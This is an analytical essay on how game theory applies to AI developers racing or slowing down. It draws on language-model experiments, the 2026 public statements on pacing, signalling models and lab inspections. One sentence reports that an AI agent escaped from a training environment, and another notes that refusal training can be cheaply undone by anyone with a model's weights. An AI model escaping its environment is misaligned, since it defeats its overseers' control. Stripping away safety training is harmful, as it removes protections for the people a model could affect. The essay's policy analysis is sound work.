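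A successful stag hunt was worth 4 to each hunter, a failed one was worth 0, and hunting hare was always worth 2. In a group of five that needed three stag hunters, an agent did better hunting stag if it thought each of the others was at least 39 percent likely to do the same. With one agent in five corrupted, the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 97 percent of rounds. With four in five corrupted, they would still have succeeded in 78 percent, but the actual success rate fell to 12 percent because the program had reversed so many choices.

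Liu and colleagues also checked 2,852 of the models' decisions and found that 83 to 85 percent matched simple cutoff rules based on how many others had reported hunting. Llama 3.1 8B matched them only about 62 percent of the time. So most of these models acted roughly as if they used a confidence threshold, which is one of the theory's two requirements. However, their instructions were to help the group reach the best equilibrium, and a developer's adviser may not have that goal.

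### Language models and people in an AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in a simulated AI development race. In each round, each of two companies chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more that round. The race ends at random after at least five rounds, and the leader wins 100. But the leader may lose everything, and the probability of this rises with its share of unsafe rounds. The maximum probability is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a leader that was unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

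People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. The figures for the models were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| 340 people | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but individual people varied much more than copies of any one model. In a statistical analysis, the rival's previous move best predicted what people did next, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was which company was ahead, and for two of the Gemini models it was the assigned level of risk.

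People also responded less to risk than the theory predicts. In an evolutionary model of the race, unsafe choices fall from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. Domingos and Han's original study of the human players found no clear difference between those two risk levels.

Some models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A model like this might choose safety for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

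### Private signals and beliefs about beliefs

None of these stag hunt or AI race experiments gave models slightly different private estimates of the same payoff, or varied what each model believed about the other's beliefs. In the AI race, both companies saw the same state before every choice. Liu and colleagues made reports unreliable, but every agent knew the payoffs and read the same public record.

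*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) comes closer. In its games, two models with different personas try to choose the same word. In one condition each knows the other's persona, and in another neither does. In a third, only one knows the other's persona, so the model that doesn't should choose the word that fits its own persona, which its partner can predict. This tests whether a model can use what its partner knows. But the instructions always make it common knowledge who knows what, which rules out doubt about what a partner knows.

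*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) directly compares language models with a global-game prediction. In its simulation of the run on Silicon Valley Bank, 81 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with a prediction of more than 99 percent. Among insured depositors, 35 percent withdrew. The lower rate among insured depositors fits the theory, since they have less reason to fear other depositors' withdrawals. But news spread gradually through a social network, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of private estimates.

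A direct test would be to give two models separate noisy estimates of V, keep T and L fixed, and check whether the models switch from racing to restraint near the predicted cutoff. The same models could then play with a shared estimate, as the participants in the currency-attack game did.

### From the laboratory to AI developers

AI developers may not reason much further ahead than people playing for a few dollars, even though they have far more at stake and can hire experts. Training made only a modest difference in the canteen game. Students taking a course on AI and multi-agent systems lost $0.83 a round, compared with $1.59 for the online players, but they too switched from the canteen to the office at around 8:50.

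Better reasoning would not necessarily help cooperation either. At V = 10, the developers who cooperate in the message game are those who stop following the chain early. An expert who understands the whole chain should still restrain if the rival is likely to stop after a step or two, so the outcome depends on what each side thinks of the other's advisers. If both sides rely on models that can follow the chain much further than people can, and both know it, this source of cooperation could disappear. Some models did reason backward to war in the international relations games, which suggests that this is possible, but those games ran for a known number of periods, and an AI race has no announced last round.

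Laboratory participants also lose less when they trust wrongly. If an attack on a currency fails in an experiment, the participants lose a small sum and can try again. A developer that holds back while its rival does not may lose its position permanently and never get another chance to learn where its rival's cutoff lies. I therefore put more weight on the finding that behavior changes with the stakes than on the finding that people cooperate somewhat more than the theory predicts.

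The experiments with models give developers little basis for predicting what a rival's AI adviser will recommend. GPT-5.1 cooperated in 55 percent of stag hunts, while its successor, GPT-5.2, cooperated in 31 percent. Even knowing which model a rival uses would not be enough, because a model's choices also depend on its instructions. Pham and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano personas with different appetites for risk in simulated AI races among three to five companies. When it was in the lead, the model chose unsafe development 6 percent of the time with the most cautious personas and 63 percent of the time with the boldest.

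## Whether public statements and inspection can create shared confidence among AI developers

Developers who cannot predict how a rival or its AI adviser will reason can still tell each other what they want or let outsiders inspect them. Several did both in 2026. Common p-belief, a weaker standard than common knowledge, required only that each developer become confident enough that the others would hold back and that the others were confident too.

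### What the statements made public

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each said he would favor slowing down if others did. Taken at face value, the remarks imply that both companies are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would race even if its rival slowed. But neither man said how confident he would need to be that the others would slow. A developer that needed 10 percent confidence could have made the same statement as one that needed 90 percent, and both remarks can be true even while both companies race.

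*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of the companies that build the most capable AI, had 1,171 signatures on July 29. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

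A public list of signatories is well suited to creating common knowledge. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the senior scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, both appear on it, so each can see that the other signed and knows that his own name is just as visible. The list made it common knowledge that they think the tools are needed, but nobody promised to slow down, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. The signatories also declared that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no one is willing to stop unilaterally. In the payoff table, that amounts to a public admission that L, the loss from holding back alone, is large. A rival reading the statement had reason to think that both V and L were higher than it had supposed, which tells it little about whether the others would hold back.

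The September endorsements came closer to a conversation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace on Saturday, September 12, at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Each reply named Amodei, which showed that its author knew of the essay, and all the replies were visible to everyone.

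Berkowitz pointed out that they had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the regulated companies. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. So a company that feared disaster and one that only wanted friendlier rules both had a reason to post the same words that day.

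Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic would match its restraint and a 50 percent chance that it would race regardless. If OpenAI believes both kinds of company are equally likely to publish the essay, reading it leaves its estimate that Anthropic would match at 50 percent. If it believes the matching kind is twice as likely to publish, its estimate rises to 67 percent, above the 60 percent it would need at V = 10. If it believes the matching kind is only 10 percent more likely to publish, its estimate rises to 52 percent. Everyone has read the same essay, but Anthropic does not know which conclusion OpenAI drew. Doubt about the other side's beliefs can therefore remain after a public event when people disagree about what the event is evidence of.

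### Investors and the White House

Connor Martin, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Such an assurance would matter only if they were in an assurance game instead.

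Martin also points to the stock market. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the endorsements. If investors reward the company that races and sell shares in the one that holds back, T and L both rise. At V = 10, raising each from 6 to 8 lifts the confidence threshold from 60 to 80 percent. Rivals can watch share prices too, so each knows the other is under this pressure. Altman eased the pressure somewhat by saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic listed its shares in November.

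On September 13, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". On September 29, he and six AI companies publicly signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signing could therefore make companies more confident that their rivals would accept audits without making them more confident that their rivals would slow down.

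### The Chinese replies

Amodei's September essay called for cooperation with China on pacing. It also warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry also objected, and the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) sums up its response.

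Chinese officials have also voiced concerns. Castillo and Chan note that Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for AI governance, and that the head of the Ministry of State Security has urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. These statements come from the state rather than from developers, and they don't establish whether a Chinese developer would slow down if American ones did.

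The exchange revealed more about what each side thinks of the other. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because otherwise "unpaced" Chinese projects would pull ahead. A Chinese official who reads this learns that a leading American developer expects China to race, and that the American slowdown would end if China caught up. If the chip controls stay in place, holding back could also leave China behind permanently, which makes its L large. The essay may have spread the belief that AI is dangerous while making each side less confident that the other would show restraint.

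In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let one side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it would not show how fast either side is developing AI.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements Amodei thinks are possible with China, from easiest to hardest. They range from banning a few obviously dangerous uses, through testing models before release, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may add a lot of safety. If he is right, a partial slowdown lowers the threshold. Suppose it brings half the benefit of a full slowdown, so V is 5 instead of 10, but leaves only a quarter of the exposure, so T and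 L are 1.5 instead of 6. The threshold is then 30 percent instead of 60. If V, T and L all shrink in the same proportion, the threshold stays at 60 percent.

### The exchange over capability limits

In November Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and can also be expressed as perplexity. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

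OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that it proposed no first limit, named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for a breach. But OpenAI did point out that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment.

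Amodei's second essay appeared on the same day. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), "responding in kind" to Pachocki.

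Here one company answered another's disclosure with its own, and both gave something up. The two can now watch the same kind of number, a model's loss. In Grafenhofer and Kuhle's version of the message game, that was enough to restore cooperation. But loss is an imperfect measure because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning if they used it as the limit. A developer could keep to a limit on loss and still race in reinforcement learning. The figures also show how close the companies are to each other, and in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals who know they are close take more risks.

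The effect of Anthropic's delay is hard to estimate. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that the pause sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the 14-day wait more important. He estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place as AI took over the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

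OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic in November, each for a matter of weeks, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. In the global game, reasoning can start from the top only if some developer would hold back even against a racing rival. Both companies did so, but their short pauses don't show that either would hold back for a year, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

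### Which signals an aggressive rival would copy

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest work out what kind of cost could make a promise of restraint believable. In their model, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war that would hurt both sides. If the rival holds off, the leading state acquires AI powerful enough to dominate the rival and chooses whether to do so. Only an aggressive state gains from domination. The rival would lose more from being dominated than from a war.

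Suppose war lowers each side's payoff by 10 and domination is worth 50 to an aggressive state. The table shows what each type would stake on a signal that persuaded the rival not to attack.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Most a restrained state would stake | Most an aggressive state would stake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | 10 | 60 | None |
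| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | 10 | 60 | None |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Any amount | Any amount | Both types keep the promise if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Any amount | Any amount | Both types keep the promise if the deposit is at least 50 |

Spending money up front can't show that a state is restrained, because any amount high enough to deter an aggressive state would also deter a restrained one. The aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted. It avoids a war that costs 10 and goes on to win 50, so it would pay up to 60. A restrained state would rather fight than pay more than 10.

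With penalties and deposits in place, even an aggressive state does better to keep its word. Both types of state accept them, so the rival learns nothing about the state's motives from this either, but it can still become confident of the state's conduct.

A signal can separate the types in one case. An aggressive state might be so afraid of being overtaken that it would lose more by leaving its advantage unused than by going to war, say 12 instead of 10. If the penalty for breaking the promise is above 60, such a state would rather fight at once than make the promise, and its refusal reveals its type. Sunk costs don't separate the types even in this case.

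Both signals that work require a state to risk losing more than it could gain by breaking its promise, and world domination would be a large gain. The loss of reputation may be much smaller. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state that no longer depends on others has little to fear from their disapproval. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit of AI chips, housed in a country that could seize or destroy them while the owner uses them remotely, but a dominant state might take them back by force.

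Leaders also change. If the rival would lose 100 by being dominated and 10 in a war, it holds off only while it thinks the chance of being dominated is at most 10 percent, the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. Patell and Guest apply this limit to the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive. But in their equilibrium the penalty already restrains aggressive leaders, so the danger comes only from those who would gain more from domination than they would lose from the penalty.

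Doubt can help the leading state. Its rival may be unsure whether domination is technically possible, whether the leading state will achieve it, and whether it would use that power. If the rival puts those chances at 40, 50 and 50 percent, the overall risk is 10 percent, and a weak signal may be enough to keep the peace. Patell and Guest think a rival with such doubts is more realistic than one certain it will be dominated. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, though they think regular contact can renew reassurance as leaders change.

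Anthropic's delay is a sunk cost in this scheme, since the company can't recover the six weeks. Unlike spending money, delaying uses up part of a lead, which matters most to a developer bent on winning. Even that developer would accept the delay if it expected its rivals to slow down by more than six weeks in response. So a delay is convincing only if it gives up more ground than the developer could hope to win back. On Lifland's estimate of two to three days, this delay would be easy to imitate.

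Lifland proposes a signal that would be harder to copy. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei objects that a pause longer than the American lead would hand the lead to China. Lifland replies that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead, so no route is safe without China's cooperation anyway.

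The public promises come closer to tying hands. Sacks's dare gave the companies a critic with a reason to hold them to their word, and the 1,171 signatories include people the companies would not want to lose. Amodei writes that recruits often chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that competitors took more interest in it once those recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic. The risk of losing staff matters while companies are still competing for them, but it would matter much less to a company that had already won.

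### What inspectors can see

A penalty for breaking a promise deters only if someone can detect the breach. Amodei's September plan would give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, ABC News reports. By late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives evaluators the tasks of verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key figures. The figures it proposes include how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. All of these tasks concern the company's conduct. An evaluator with employee-like access could see whether a pretraining run had started early, or whether a new model had begun working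 on its successor before the 14 days were up.

A clean inspection report is stronger evidence of compliance when the inspector is more likely to catch violations. Suppose honest developers always pass inspection, and a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is secretly racing. If the inspector catches 90 percent of secret racers, a clean report raises the developer's confidence that its rival is honest to 91 percent. If the inspector catches only 30 percent, confidence rises to 59 percent, just short of the 60 percent needed at V = 10.

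Secret sites are one reason the chance of detection might be low. Patell and Guest argue that a suspicious rival has to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are as described and that there are no others. Ruling out hidden data centers could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. One inspection would not settle the first claim for long, because anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

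Secrecy between competitors limits what others can learn from an inspection. Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluation group, extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

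This resembles an accountant who announces in front of Rosa and Karim that both bakeries are solvent, without showing them the books. The announcement creates shared confidence if each baker trusts the accountant and thinks the other does too. For developers, one evaluator publishing reports on both companies together would do this better than giving each company's management a separate report, which would leave each company unsure what the other had read. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot tell either company anything about developers in China.

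Inspectors cannot observe what a developer would do after winning. A developer that plans to share the gains has the same reasons to pass inspections beforehand as one that plans to keep them, so a rival who thought the two equally likely should still think so after a clean report. Evaluators might find internal plans, but plans can change. Inspectors also cannot observe whether a developer values shared abundance, because the real test would be how it behaves when it could take nearly everything, and no developer has been in that position.

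Developers don't need to know each other's motives as long as none of them is about to win, because the confidence threshold concerns whether a rival shows restraint, whatever its reasons. If inspection exposes a breach early enough to halve both T and L, from 6 to 3, the threshold at V = 10 drops from 60 to 30 percent. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, a modest improvement in detection could also end cooperation. Inspection also offers less protection as one developer pulls ahead, because its rivals could detect a breach and still be unable to catch up.
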